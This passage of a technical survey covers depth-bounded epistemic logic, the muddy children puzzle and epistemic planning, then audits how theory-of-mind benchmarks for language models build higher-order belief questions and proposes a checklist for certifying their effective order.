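Modal depth depends on how a formula is written, so two logically equivalent formulas can differ in depth. The sentence "it is sunny, and Ben either knows that it is raining or does not know it" adds no information to "it is sunny", but it has depth 1. An agent with depth 0 can know the shorter sentence but not the longer one. Padding can therefore make a question exceed a respondent's depth bound without requiring any more insight into what anyone knows.

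### Announcements use up depth

Logicians write [φ]ψ for "if φ is true, then ψ holds after a public announcement of φ". The standard rule connecting announcements with knowledge is

[φ]Kₐ ψ ↔ (φ → Kₐ[φ]ψ).

Agent a will know ψ after a true announcement of φ exactly when a already knows [φ]ψ, that announcing φ would make ψ true. Arthaud and Rinard define the depth of [φ]ψ as md(φ) + md(ψ), so the agent needs that much depth before the announcement but only md(ψ) afterwards. These requirements match if hearing φ reduces the agent's depth by md(φ). "At least one of you is muddy" is a plain fact, so hearing it leaves the agent's depth unchanged, while hearing "Ben does not know that he is muddy" reduces it by 1.

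Some agents may not have enough depth left to pay. To allow for them, the logic updates the model in five steps:

1. Keep every world as it was, to represent the possibility that nobody announced anything.
2. Add a second copy of each world where φ is true, to represent the possibility that someone announced φ.
3. Give each agent the same links within each copy as before.
4. Wherever an agent has depth below md(φ), link the two copies of that world for that agent, and fill in any further links needed so that whatever it can reach in several steps it can also reach in one.
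5. In the second copy, subtract md(φ) from the depth of every agent who was deep enough. The others keep the depth they had.

An agent that is too shallow cannot tell whether the announcement took place. If it knows its own depth, it keeps exactly the knowledge it had about plain facts and about its own knowledge of them, but it can lose knowledge about other agents. Suppose Amy knew that Ben did not know p, and he would have learned p from the announcement. If she is too shallow for the announcement, she can no longer be sure that he does not know p. For agents that know they are deep enough, the standard rule still holds.

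In standard public announcement logic, a speaker can always merge two successive announcements into one, but this doesn't hold when agents have bounded depth. An agent with depth 1 can follow one statement of depth 1 and then miss another. If the speaker merges the two into a single statement of depth 2, the agent misses both. A tester who rewrites a story to be more concise could therefore make it harder to follow without changing its content.

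### Amnesia and knowledge leakage

Arthaud and Rinard considered two simpler kinds of update that do not copy any worlds, and rejected both.

The eager version deletes every world where the announcement is false and subtracts the announcement's depth from each agent's depth. Agents whose depth is less than the announcement's end up with negative depth. Since even a plain fact requires depth 0, they then know nothing, a fault that Arthaud and Rinard call amnesia. If Carol has depth 0 and hears that Ben does not know he is muddy, she no longer knows that Amy is muddy, even though she can see the mud on her.

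The asymmetric version reduces the depth and changes the links of only the agents who can follow the announcement. This prevents amnesia but allows knowledge leakage, in which a shallow agent comes to know what a deeper one has learned. For example, suppose Amy, Ben and Carol are all muddy, and their father has said that at least one of them is. Amy has depth 2 and Ben has depth 1. Someone announces, "Ben knows that Carol does not know that she is muddy." The announcement has depth 2, so Amy can follow it but Ben cannot. It is false only in worlds where Amy is clean and Carol is muddy. Amy can see that Carol is muddy, so she concludes that she herself is muddy.

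Ben considers two worlds possible, one where he is muddy and one where he is clean. In both, the update has cut Amy's link to the world where she is clean, so Ben now knows that Amy knows she is muddy, even though he could not follow the announcement. Copying the worlds prevents this, because Ben then also considers it possible that nobody made the announcement, in which case Amy would not know she is muddy.

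The version with copied worlds has neither fault, but it treats a listener with limited reasoning depth a little strangely. In this logic, a child who hears a sentence that is too complicated for her cannot tell that anyone has spoken, though a real child usually would.

### Three muddy children, step by step

In this version of the puzzle, Amy, Ben and Carol are again all muddy, and the father has already made his statement. Carol then says, "I do not know that I am muddy." Ben says the same about himself. Can Amy now work out that she is muddy?

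A perfect reasoner in Amy's place would argue as follows. "Suppose I am clean. Then Ben sees that only Carol is muddy. If he were clean too, Carol would have seen two clean foreheads and known that she was muddy, but she said she did not know. So Ben would have concluded that he was muddy. But he said he did not know, so I must be muddy." The argument requires Amy to think about what Ben would conclude from Carol not knowing whether she was muddy.

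In this example, Amy has depth 2, Ben has depth 1 and Carol has depth 0, and everyone knows this. Three letters describe each world, one each for Amy, Ben and Carol in that order, with M for muddy and C for clean. The second column lists only the worlds in which every announcement so far has taken place.

| Moment | Worlds | Worlds Amy considers possible | Amy's depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the father speaks | MMM, MMC, MCM, MCC, CMM, CMC, CCM | MMM, CMM | 2 |
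| After Carol speaks | MMM, MMC, MCM, MCC, CMM, CMC | MMM, CMM | 1 |
| After Ben speaks | MMM, MMC, MCM, MCC | MMM | 0 |

Carol's statement is false only in CCM, where she sees two clean foreheads and would know that she is muddy. It uses one unit of Amy's depth and does not yet tell her anything about her own forehead, but it changes what Ben would know if Amy were clean. In CMM, Ben can now rule out CCM, so he would know that he is muddy. In CMC, he would know it from the father's statement alone. Ben's statement that he does not know is therefore false in both worlds. It uses Amy's last unit of depth and leaves MMM as the only world she considers possible. She can still know "I am muddy" because it has depth 0.

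The full model also contains the copies in which one or both statements were never made. It grows from 7 worlds to 13 and then to 23, but Amy has no links to the extra worlds.

Now give Amy depth 1 instead. She follows Carol's statement, which reduces her depth to 0. Ben's statement has depth 1, so she misses it and cannot tell whether he spoke. She considers three possibilities:

- Ben has spoken, and all three children are muddy.
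- Ben has not spoken, and all three are muddy.
- Ben has not spoken, and she is clean while the others are muddy.

Because of the third possibility, she does not know that she is muddy.

Amy can also fail when she has enough depth herself. This happens if she again has depth 2 but knows that Ben has depth 0. Ben then misses Carol's statement, so if Amy were clean, he would still consider CCM possible and would truthfully say that he did not know. His statement therefore no longer rules out CMM, and Amy cannot tell whether she is muddy. She also fails if Ben has depth 1 but she thinks he might have depth 0. Both children then reason correctly, and she fails only because she does not know how deeply he can reason.

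The update requires only that an announcement be true, not that the speaker know it. Carol's statement has depth 1, so she could not know it with depth 0. A test that gives its characters different depths can avoid this problem by having the father report each child's state of knowledge.

### How much depth the puzzle requires

Arthaud and Rinard generalise the example to k muddy children. All of them except Amy say in turn that they do not know they are muddy. Under the paper's lower bound, if Amy then knows that she is muddy, she must have started with depth at least k − 1 and known that she had it. This means depth 2 for three muddy children and depth 5 for six.

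The lower bound holds because each of the k − 1 announcements uses up one unit of depth. If Amy starts with fewer than k − 1 units, she runs out before the last announcement and cannot tell whether it took place, so she still considers it possible that she is clean.

The upper bound is a condition that guarantees success. For three children it is the formula

K₁(P₁(2) ∧ K₂(P₂(1) ∧ K₃ P₃(0))).

Amy knows that she has depth at least 2, and that Ben knows that he has depth at least 1, and that Carol knows that she has depth at least 0. The last part is trivial, since nobody has negative depth in this logic. With more children the chain gets longer, and the required depth falls by one at each link. For every muddy child to solve the puzzle, each needs such a chain running through the others. These bounds match those Kline found for three children.

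There is a small gap between the two bounds. The longer version of Arthaud and Rinard's paper strengthens the lower bound with conditions on the other children, but these are one level weaker than those in the upper bound. With three children, they do not restrict Ben's depth, even though Amy fails when it is 0.

The requirement that Amy know her own depth also has an exception under the published definitions. In an example with two muddy children, Amy has depth 1 in the actual world but depth 0 in the world where she is clean. Ben's "I do not know" is false in the world where she is clean, so the update makes no second copy of that world. Only the actual world remains for Amy, so she knows that she is muddy, even though she did not know beforehand that she had depth 1. The exception cannot arise if all the children know their own depths, which a test can stipulate.

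### What the complexity results mean for generating tests

If a story specifies all the worlds and links, a program that generates questions about it has to check whether a formula is true at the actual world, which is called model checking. If the story only lists premises and the question is whether a conclusion follows, the program has to find out whether any model makes the premises true and the conclusion false, which is a satisfiability problem.

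Without announcements, bounded depth makes neither model checking nor satisfiability fundamentally harder than in S5. Model checking still takes polynomial time, and satisfiability with two or more agents is still PSPACE-complete. A program can therefore decide satisfiability with memory polynomial in the formula's length, but its running time may grow exponentially.

Announcements make model checking harder because an update can nearly double the number of worlds. Arthaud and Rinard's algorithm takes time proportional to the size of the model multiplied by 2²ⁿ, where n is the length of the formula. They also prove that the problem is NP-hard by showing that it can encode a standard hard problem, deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a given formula. The proof starts with a single world and one agent per variable, each with a different depth. A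 series of trivially true but deeply nested announcements then splits the world. Each announcement creates copies in which one more agent has run out of depth, alongside copies in which that agent has some left. By the end there is a world for every combination, and "this agent has depth at least 1" can stand for "this variable is true". One further agent, who was too shallow for any of the announcements, cannot tell these worlds apart. That agent considers the formula possible exactly when some combination satisfies it.

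The growth is manageable for puzzles short enough for people to read. The muddy children puzzle with five children has 31 worlds after the father's statement and at most 496 after four more announcements. With ten children and nine announcements, the limit is 523,776. The amnesiac and leaky versions avoid this growth, and model checking for both takes polynomial time.

A generator can often use the standard update instead, which only ever removes worlds and gives the correct answers if the story stipulates that all the characters are perfect reasoners. The depth-bounded update is necessary when the characters have limited depth, or when the tester wants to predict which questions a respondent with a given bound will get wrong. Arthaud and Rinard have published a Python library that does model checking for standard public announcement logic and all three depth-bounded versions.

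### Later work on bounded depth

*Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, Burigana and Montali, 2024) describes a planner, a program that looks for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. The goal may concern what agents know, such as that Ben knows a secret and Amy does not know that he knows it. No algorithm can decide in general whether such a plan exists, so the planner reasons only to a fixed depth b. After each action, it replaces its model with the smallest model that satisfies the same formulas of depth b or less. For example, if p is true at every world in a chain of b links, the chain shrinks to a single world linked to itself.

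These simplified models lose accuracy much as an agent uses up its budget in Arthaud and Rinard's logic. If two models agree up to depth b, then after an action whose conditions have depth c, they are only guaranteed to agree up to depth b − c. Arthaud and Rinard chose their subtraction rule to fit the standard rule for announcements, whereas the b − c rule is a theorem about ordinary models. The planner's depth stays at b as long as simplifying the model has lost nothing, but an agent in Arthaud and Rinard's logic loses depth with every nested announcement it follows, even in a very simple situation.

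The planner starts with b equal to the depth of the goal and raises b one level at a time until it finds a plan. In the 2025 version, Bolander and colleagues describe the result as a plan that requires the lowest reasoning depth. A tester could use the same procedure to estimate the depth a task needs, instead of judging it from the task's wording.

One of their examples shows how far a task's depth can differ from the depth of the situation. An agent has to turn on several switches, each in front of a different colleague, while everyone else believes that nothing has happened. Each switch adds more beliefs about beliefs, but the goal, that all the switches are on, has depth 0. With eight switches, the depth-bounded planner took 16 seconds, and a planner that tracked all the nested beliefs took five minutes.

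Each time the bound b rises by one, the planner's worst-case running time gains another level of exponential growth, because deeper formulas can tell many more situations apart. Bolander and colleagues show how to calculate the number of situations for a given depth. With one plain fact, two agents and no restrictions on the links, there are 2 situations at depth 0, 32 at depth 1 and about 3.7 × 10¹⁹ at depth 2. These figures describe the worst case for a planner, and a story in a test involves only a few of the possible situations.

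*Decidable Multi-agent Epistemic Planning* (Feng and Lakemeyer, 2026) instead limits what agents understand about how actions change one another's minds. An agent of order k has a theory of how actions work, which includes theories of order k − 1 for the other agents. This bound makes the planning problem decidable, but it also prevents an agent from fully modeling another agent of the same order, because taking the other's perspective uses up one level. Arthaud and Rinard's logic has a similar consequence. If Amy and Ben both have depth 2, Ben can know a formula of depth 2, but Amy cannot know that he knows it, since that would take depth 3. She can still know that he has depth 2, because depth atoms are plain facts.

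Unlike modal depth, Feng and Lakemeyer's measure does not rise when the same agent appears twice in a row, so "Amy knows that Amy knows p" is no deeper than "Amy knows p". This is another reason for a test not to repeat a character in this way.

A budget can limit an agent's access to information instead of its depth of reasoning. *Dynamic Epistemic Logic of Resource Bounded Information Mining Agents* (Dolgorukov, Galimullin and Gladyshev, 2024) describes perfect reasoners who pay for answers to questions. In one example, two countries share the cost of a telescope that will settle some fact about the universe. A third country sees them build it and so knows that they know the answer, but does not learn it. By contrast, a listener who hears an announcement that is too deep for them cannot tell whether the others have learned anything. Updates in Dolgorukov and colleagues' logic never add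 worlds, and model checking takes polynomial time.

### Predictions

Arthaud and Rinard's logic leads to several testable predictions when the respondent is a language model. Each assumes that the model has a fixed depth bound, such as 2.

1. There is a sharp cutoff. The model answers questions up to second order correctly and does not know the answers to third-order questions. Its accuracy stays level up to the bound and then falls to whatever guessing would achieve, with no gradual decline.
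2. Below the cutoff, the model draws every consequence of what it knows. Longer chains of ordinary inference do not cause errors as long as no formula in them exceeds the bound.
3. Nested statements use up depth, and plain ones do not. After a public statement such as "Ben does not know that he is muddy", the model can answer first-order questions about the new situation but no longer second-order ones.
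4. Taking a character's place is easier than answering questions about that character. To work out that it is muddy from Amy's position in the three-child puzzle, the model needs depth 2. To work out as an observer that Amy knows she is muddy, it needs depth 3, with two units for the statements and one for "Amy knows".
5. A statement that is too deep for the model leaves its knowledge of plain facts intact. It can still say who is muddy among the children it can see, which an agent with amnesia could not.
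6. Answers depend on what the characters know about each other's depth. If the story says that Ben can follow Carol's statement, and that Amy knows this, she can work out that she is muddy. If it says that Amy is unsure whether Ben can follow it, she cannot, and a model with enough depth to follow the puzzle changes its answer accordingly.

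## Writing story questions that need the depth they name

The logic of bounded depth predicts that a respondent with a depth bound of 2 will fail every third-order question. A test can check this only if answering its third-order questions requires following three layers of belief. Many published questions don't meet that condition. Suppose Amy, Ben and Carol are standing together looking at a cake on a shelf. "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks the cake is?" is a third-order question, but anyone who knows where the cake is will get it right without working out what anyone believes.

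### Effective order

You and colleagues measure the story together with the question. They split the question into its belief prefixes, which are the first few characters read from the outside in. Here the prefixes are Amy, then Amy-Ben, then Amy-Ben-Carol. Each one corresponds to a question of its own, starting with where Amy thinks the cake is. For each prefix, they look through the whole story for the latest event that supports it, using two rules:

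- An event supports the first prefix, Amy, if it set Amy's own belief about where the cake is.
- An event supports a longer prefix if Amy observed it and awareness of it runs along the chain. Each later character must either have shared the event openly with the one named before, or have observed it while the one named before looked on. A character whom the others wrongly believe to have observed the event also counts.

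The latest supporting event settles the prefix. If a question has order k and the events s₁, …, sₖ settle its prefixes, its effective order is the number of distinct events among them, r = |{s₁, …, sₖ}|, which is at most k. A question with r = k is a full-order question.

The following story has three events:

1. Amy, Ben and Carol are in the kitchen and see the cake in the box. Carol then leaves.
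2. Amy moves the cake to the crate while Ben watches. Ben then leaves.
3. Amy moves the cake to the shelf.

| Belief prefix | Event that settles it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Amy | 3 | shelf |
| Amy-Ben | 2 | crate |
| Amy-Ben-Carol | 1 | box |

Event 3 cannot settle Amy-Ben, because Ben was out of the room and Amy knows it. Event 2 cannot settle Amy-Ben-Carol for the same reason. Three different events settle the three prefixes, so the question has effective order three. If everyone stays in the kitchen throughout, event 3 settles all three prefixes, and the same question has effective order one.

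In the second rule, the order of the names matters. In the story of Ayla and Murat, Murat sees through the window that Ayla is moving the chocolate. This event supports the prefix Murat-Ayla but not Ayla-Murat, because Ayla does not know he saw her. "Where does Ayla think Murat will look?" is therefore a full-order question. The move to the toy box determines Ayla's own belief, while the earlier event, when Murat put the chocolate in the drawer, determines what she thinks Murat believes.

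### Shorter routes to the same answer

The answer to the third-order question about the cake is "the box", which is also where Carol thinks the cake is. A respondent who ignores Amy and Ben and reports only Carol's belief therefore gets the question right. Effective order does not detect this shortcut, because a prefix drops characters from the inner end of the chain and the shortcut drops them from the outer end.

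A private message can make the two answers differ. After event 3, Amy texts Carol that the cake is on the shelf. Carol now thinks the cake is on the shelf, and Amy knows that she does. But Ben doesn't know about the text, so Amy still thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks the cake is in the box. The effective order is still three, and reporting Carol's belief now gives a wrong answer.

One shortcut remains, because a respondent who ignores only Amy and works out where Ben thinks Carol thinks the cake is will also answer "the box". A second message removes this shortcut. If Carol texts Ben that the cake is on the shelf and Amy does not find out, Ben will think Carol thinks it is on the shelf, but Amy will still think Ben thinks Carol thinks it is in the box.

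| Whose belief | Carol and Ben leave | Everyone stays | Amy also texts Carol | Carol then texts Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | shelf | shelf | shelf | shelf |
| Ben | crate | shelf | crate | shelf |
| Carol | box | shelf | shelf | shelf |
| Amy-Ben | crate | shelf | crate | crate |
| Amy-Carol | box | shelf | shelf | shelf |
| Ben-Carol | box | shelf | box | shelf |
| Amy-Ben-Carol | box | shelf | box | box |
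| Effective order | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

You et al. call a question shortcut-resistant if its answer differs from the answer to every shorter prefix, from the outermost and innermost characters' own beliefs, and from the real location. The version with one text message passes this test, even though dropping Amy from the chain leaves the answer unchanged. A stricter writer would check every shortened chain, of which there are six for a third-order question and 30 for a fifth-order question with five different characters.

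Psychologists had already found this problem in tests for adults. In *Is Recursive "Mindreading" Really an Exception to Limitations on Recursive Thinking?*, Wilson, Hruby and colleagues (2023) examined an earlier study's true-or-false question that was meant to need nine levels. They shortened the chain from either end in all 16 possible ways, and 14 of these versions had the same answer as the original, "false". Some overlap is almost unavoidable when there are only two possible answers.

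Wilson and colleagues proposed that a test should catch respondents who reason through only part of the chain. They wrote new stories in which the characters' views differ more, and offered seven possible answers, with wrong options that match what a shortened chain would give. In one story, several members of a family move or lose track of a drawing. Its fifth-order question has a different answer for each chain that keeps only the last one, two, three or four characters. Keeping only the first one or two characters also gives a wrong answer, but keeping the first three or four gives the right one. Wilson and colleagues could not remove this shortcut without making the stories much longer and more complicated. Even so, 17% of people answered fifth-order questions correctly on the new stories, compared with 80% on the old ones.

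### How four benchmarks build their questions

Le, Boureau and Nickel (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering*, introduced ToMi, a set of computer-generated stories modelled on the Sally-Anne story. A program picks two main characters, a room, an object and two containers. Both characters enter the room, where the object is in the first container. One character moves the object to the second container, and the other leaves before or after the move and may later come back or enter a different room. The program adds irrelevant sentences, such as "Jackson loves the strawberry", and sometimes a third character who comes and goes. It keeps generating stories until it has equal numbers of stories with no false belief, a first-order false belief and a second-order false belief.

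The object moves only once, so there is little for the characters to disagree about. Arodi and Cheung (2021), in *Textual Time Travel*, print a typical example. William and Jackson are in a bedroom where an apple is in a red envelope. Jackson leaves, and William moves the apple to a green basket. The story comes with a second-order question in each direction:

- "Where does William think that Jackson searches for the apple?" has effective order two. The move settles William's own belief, and the apple's first location settles William-Jackson.
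- "Where does Jackson think that William searches for the apple?" has effective order one. Jackson last knew of the apple when it was in the envelope and William was with him, and this settles both prefixes.

He, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *HI-TOM*, extended the design to fourth-order questions. In their benchmark, Hi-ToM, five characters enter a room together, then take turns moving an object or leaving it alone, and each walks out after their turn. A story has one to three such chapters. In half of the stories, characters who have left the room also make false claims about where an object is, either publicly or to one other person. Each story comes with a list of assumptions, including that characters tend to trust someone who left the room later than they did. A program tracks each character's beliefs, fills in question templates with randomly chosen names, and works out the answers.

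Naming another character in a question often doesn't change the settling event, because the characters leave one at a time. In a chapter without claims, the last event that several characters all witnessed is the last one before the first of them left. Another name changes the settling event only if that character left before everyone already named and the object moved in between. A fourth-order question is therefore full-order only if it names the characters in the reverse of the order in which they left and the object moved between each of those exits and the next. Four names chosen at random are in that order one time in 24.

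*Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes ExploreToM, a benchmark with a wider range of events. Its stories consist of actions such as leaving a room, moving an object, salting an apple or telling someone a piece of news. Each action updates three records: the facts, what each character believes, and what each character believes every other character believes. If Beth leaves the kitchen, the people in the kitchen believe that she has left and that the others there know it, while anyone elsewhere still believes she is in the kitchen. Other characters may watch an action in secret or be too distracted to notice it. Both the records and the questions stop at two levels of belief.

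The program takes the answers directly from these records. A language model supplies only the names and settings, and can also rewrite the bare list of actions as more natural prose. In a check of 100 questions about the bare stories, a human reader agreed with 99% of the program's answers. Agreement was 89% for the rewritten stories.

ExploreToM also searches for stories that a given language model gets wrong. It judges partial stories by the model's accuracy on first-order questions and extends the most promising ones a few actions at a time. This finds hard stories, but not necessarily ones with many layers of belief. Sclar and colleagues call a question interesting if its answer would change if the question were about someone else. Uninteresting questions require only keeping track of the facts. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, got 58% of the interesting questions right but only 37% of the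 uninteresting ones, so much of the difficulty came from following the facts.

An interesting question doesn't have to be full-order, either. In the original cake story, "Where does Carol think Ben thinks the cake is?" is interesting because replacing Carol with Amy changes the answer from the box to the crate. But event 1 determines both where Carol thinks the cake is and where she thinks Ben thinks it is, so the question's effective order is one. Interesting questions are also rare in randomly generated stories. When Sclar and colleagues generated 1,000 such stories using only ToMi's kinds of action, roughly nine in ten of the questions were uninteresting.

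The fourth benchmark, MoToMQA, is handwritten. Street, Siy and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, wrote seven stories of about 200 words on subjects such as workplace competition and marital infidelity. Each story has 20 true-or-false statements. Ten are about mental states, with one true and one false statement at each order from two to six. The other ten are factual statements of matching length, included to check whether the respondent has understood and remembered the story. The published orders count the respondent, so they are at least one higher than the orders used here.

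### Results of the audit

You et al. worked out the effective order of the highest-level questions in the three computer-generated benchmarks. They used the generating programs' event logs, so errors in the published answers could not affect the results. For ExploreToM, they audited only the questions about locations.

| Benchmark | Highest order | Questions audited | Mean effective order | Full-order questions |
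|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 2 | 1,998 | 1.36 | 36.2% |
| ExploreToM | 2 | 3,298 | 1.07 | 6.6% |
| Hi-ToM | 4 | 120 | 2.07 | 2.5% |

Of Hi-ToM's 120 fourth-order questions, only three have effective order four, and 89 have effective order one or two. Those three all come from stories in which characters make claims, which can change one character's belief after everyone has left the room.

You and colleagues found three causes of collapse, which are easy to reproduce in the cake story:

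- **Subsumed perspectives.** A newly named character shares the event that settles an outer layer. If Carol stays to watch the move to the crate and then leaves with Ben, event 2 settles both Amy-Ben and Amy-Ben-Carol.
- **Idle gaps.** The characters see different parts of the story, but nothing relevant happens in between. If Carol leaves, then Ben leaves, and nobody moves the cake, event 1 settles every prefix.
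- **Reported mental states.** One sentence settles several layers at once. "Amy knows that Ben thinks Carol thinks the cake is in the box" gives away the whole answer.

In Hi-ToM, these account for 54%, 33% and 13% of the collapsed layers respectively. In ExploreToM, idle gaps are the most common, occurring in 2,881 of the 3,080 questions that are not full-order. Its characters often leave and return without missing anything that happens to the object in the question. ToMi has 766 questions with idle gaps and 509 with subsumed perspectives.

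Another problem is that a question's answer can match the answer to a shorter prefix or the object's real final location. In Hi-ToM, these matches become more common with each added layer. The last column below gives the share of questions that have one.

| Order in Hi-ToM | Mean effective order | Full-order questions | Coinciding answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 100% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 1.40 | 40.0% | 66.7% |
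| 3 | 1.68 | 9.2% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 2.07 | 2.5% | 85.0% |

He and colleagues had reported much less overlap, with only 22.2% of fourth-order answers matching the first-order answer for the same story. The two figures measure different things. Hi-ToM lengthens its questions by adding characters at the front, so its first-order question is about the character named last in the longer ones. He and colleagues therefore counted matches with a single shortcut, reporting what the last-named character thinks, while You and colleagues counted matches with any of several other shortcuts.

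MoToMQA has no event log, so You and colleagues had a language model identify the event that settles each prefix, which makes these results less certain. They also found that the published orders count every mental-state verb, even when two verbs are side by side rather than nested. When they counted only nested states and left out the respondent, statements published as order two had order one, those published as order three had order two, those published as order four had order three, and those published as orders five and six had orders of three to four. No statement published above order three was full-order. Among the true statements with at least three nested states, 10 of 21 repeated something the story stated outright.

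### Errors in the answer keys

Some of the published answers are wrong. Arodi and Cheung noticed this in ToMi when they looked at questions their own system had failed. In one story, Liam leaves the bedroom before Hunter moves a pineapple from the green cupboard to the blue pantry. According to ToMi's key, Liam thinks Hunter will look in the pantry, although Liam knows nothing about the move. In another, Noah leaves a room, misses the move and then enters a different room, but the key gives the answer that would be right if he had come back and seen the object's new place. The program that generates ToMi's stories had failed to update its record of beliefs in these two kinds of case. Arodi and Cheung corrected it and regenerated the stories.

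ToMi's stories can also be unclear about where containers are. In one, Jacob and Lucas are on the porch, Hunter is in the office, and an eggplant is in a red suitcase. The suitcase could be in either place until Jacob, who is on the porch, moves the eggplant. A reader has to infer the suitcase's location from that move before considering what anyone believes. *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (2023) describes a simple remedy, which is to add a sentence stating where each container is.

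In Hi-ToM, each question appears twice, once with a request to answer directly and once with a request to reason step by step. You et al. found that 138 of the 600 questions have different official answers in the two versions. Of the 120 questions at each order, 35 are affected at order two, 48 at order three and 55 at order four, with none at lower orders. A model that gives the same answer to both versions of an affected question will be marked wrong at least once. Almost half of the order-four questions have this problem, so part of any fall in accuracy with order could come from the answer key. *Mind Your Theory (2024)* argues that Hi-ToM is hard mainly because its stories demand complex reasoning, not because of theory of mind.

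### Building the structure before the story

To build their benchmark, HopToM, You et al. first planned who would know what. For each event, they specified where the object was or was said to be, whose own belief changed, who knew about the event, and who knew that the others knew. They then chose the questions, found the event that settles each prefix, and certified a question if all of these events were different. They wrote the story after this check.

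The stories use ten basic plots, which include secret observation, lies, honest mistakes, people who are in the room but not paying attention, and people who learn only later that someone else already knew. Some questions return to an earlier character, as in "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Amy thinks the cake is?" Each plot has ten variants with different names, settings, objects and wording, and each variant is written as both a narrative and a dialogue. This gives 200 texts based on 100 sequences of events.

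Every text comes with five certified questions, one at each order from one to five, and four control questions, one at each order from two to five, for a total of 1,000 certified questions and 800 controls. Each control has as many nested beliefs in its wording as certified questions of the same order, but it contains a collapsed layer or has the same answer as a lower-order question. In the narratives, the controls' mean effective order rises from 1.20 at order two to 3.10 at order five. Respondents write their own answers because a list of options can provide clues.

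### Accuracy on certified questions and controls

If collapsed layers make questions easier, models should do better on the controls than on the certified questions. The overall scores hide this difference because only the certified questions include an easy first-order question for each text. The table therefore leaves out the first-order questions, and its certified column averages the results for orders two to five.

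| Model, answering directly | Certified questions, orders 2–5 | Controls, orders 2–5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 47.3% | 55.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28.3% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27.1% | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 27.5% | 38.8% |

All four models scored about 4 to 11 percentage points higher on the controls than on the certified questions. The comparison is approximate because the certified figures cover both narratives and dialogues, while the control figures cover only narratives. This probably makes little difference, since including the dialogues changed each model's overall accuracy on certified questions by at most about two points.

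The gap also depends on the order. At order four, GPT-6 Sol did better on the controls, but the other three models did poorly on both kinds of question. Two smaller models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, did clearly better on the controls at orders two to four, but at order five weaker models' advantage on the controls shrank or reversed. A small gap therefore does not show that a model is following every layer. The model may be failing both kinds of question, and fifth-order controls still depend on about three separate events.

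Coinciding answers had a larger effect. Some questions certified as having full effective order still have them, so a respondent can reach the answer by a shortcut. Among certified questions of order two and above, Gemma correctly answered 64% of those with a shortcut and Qwen 56%, while each correctly answered 10% of the shortcut-resistant ones. The two sets may differ in other ways, but a writer who certifies effective order and ignores coinciding answers could greatly overestimate what a model can do.

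### What effective order leaves out

You and colleagues acknowledge that full effective order does not establish the minimum computation needed to answer a question. In the cake story, a respondent can answer by finding which of Amy, Ben and Carol left first and reporting where the cake was at that moment. Arodi and Cheung built a similar rule into a neural network, which went back to the earlier of the two characters' exits to answer second-order ToMi questions. That network answered 95% of the second-order questions about false beliefs correctly, compared with 89% for a standard network without the rule.

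The same rule would work for five characters who leave one by one, however deeply the question nests their beliefs. It even works with the two text messages about the cake. It fails when the characters learn something together after the first exit. Suppose Amy and Ben show Carol the cake in the crate on a video call, and then move it to a tin before Ben leaves. Amy, left alone, moves it to the shelf as before. The third-order question still has effective order three, and its answer is now "the crate", but the rule gives "the box".

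The certified questions in HopToM also follow the pattern of the original cake story, in which the longer a question's prefix, the earlier the events that settle it. The answer to a deep question is therefore often one of the first places the story mentions, and a model that guesses an early location will sometimes be right. You et al. suggest that this may explain why two of the models did slightly better at order five than at order four. The researchers mixed in other events to make the pattern harder to exploit, but they did not remove it.

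The definition of effective order does not require this pattern. Suppose that after event 3, Amy falsely tells Ben that she has put the cake in a tin. Event 3 still settles Amy's belief, but her later lie now settles Amy-Ben. Event 1 still settles Amy-Ben-Carol. The question is full-order even though the settling events no longer run steadily backward.

The definition also assumes that beliefs last until something changes them. This is reasonable for a short story about a cake, but people also expect others to forget, guess and gossip. Amy might suspect that Carol has passed her message on to Ben, and then she would no longer be sure what he thinks. Effective order covers only definite beliefs about a specified fact. You and colleagues leave uncertainty, partial trust and conclusions drawn from indirect evidence for later work.

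Each layer added to a full-order question also adds an event to track. Two comparisons help to separate the effects of layers and events. The first keeps the question's wording the same but uses fewer settling events. The second keeps the effective order the same but adds a layer. For example, if a second-order question and a third-order question both have effective order two, a difference in accuracy between them is more likely to come from the additional layer.

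### A checklist for writing questions

1. Before writing the text, list the events and decide who observes each one, who knows that they observed it, and who is wrong about this.
2. For each belief prefix, find the latest event that supports it. Publish the effective order of every question next to its order.
3. Work out the answer to every shortened chain, not only the prefixes. Change the story until as few of them as possible match the right answer, and record any that still do.
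4. Compare the right answer with the real location, the first and last places mentioned, and the object's location when the first of the named characters left.
5. Ask for a place or an object instead of "true" or "false". If the test has to offer options, include the answers that shortened chains would give.
6. Vary when the settling events happen, using lies, messages and late discoveries as well as exits.
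7. Write controls with the same order but a lower effective order, and some with a different order but the same effective order.
8. State any assumptions the answer depends on, such as who believes whom and which room each container is in.
9. Compute the answers from the list of events, then have people answer a sample without seeing the key. Check that repeated questions have the same official answer.
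10. If a language model rewrites the story, check the answers again. In ExploreToM, rewriting raised the average accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B by 12 points, partly because the new text sometimes made the characters' mental states more explicit.

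## Generating puzzles whose answers a logic program can check

The story benchmarks take their answers from a record of who saw which event, but a tester can also start from a logic problem. One program generates a random problem in dynamic epistemic logic, the branch of epistemic logic that describes how announcements and other events change what agents know. A second program works out the answer, and templates turn the problem into English. The answer is correct by definition, provided that the English means the same as the formulas.

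### MindGames

Sileo and Lernould built the first dataset of this kind. Each problem has a premise and a hypothesis, and the respondent decides whether the hypothesis is true or false. The generator chooses four things:

- **People and facts.** There are a few people, and one fact about each of them that may be true or false, such as having a muddy forehead.
- **An observation matrix.** This is a grid of ones and zeros. A 1 in row i and column j means that person i can see from the start whether the fact about person j is true.
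- **Announcements.** Everyone hears that the fact is true of someone. Up to one further announcement per person follows, such as "Alice cannot know whether Bob is muddy".
- **A hypothesis.** This is a first-order or second-order statement about what someone can know after the announcements.

The matrix depends on which of four setups the problem uses.

| Setup | Fact about each person | What each person can see |
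|---|---|---|
| Forehead | Their forehead is muddy | Everyone's forehead but their own |
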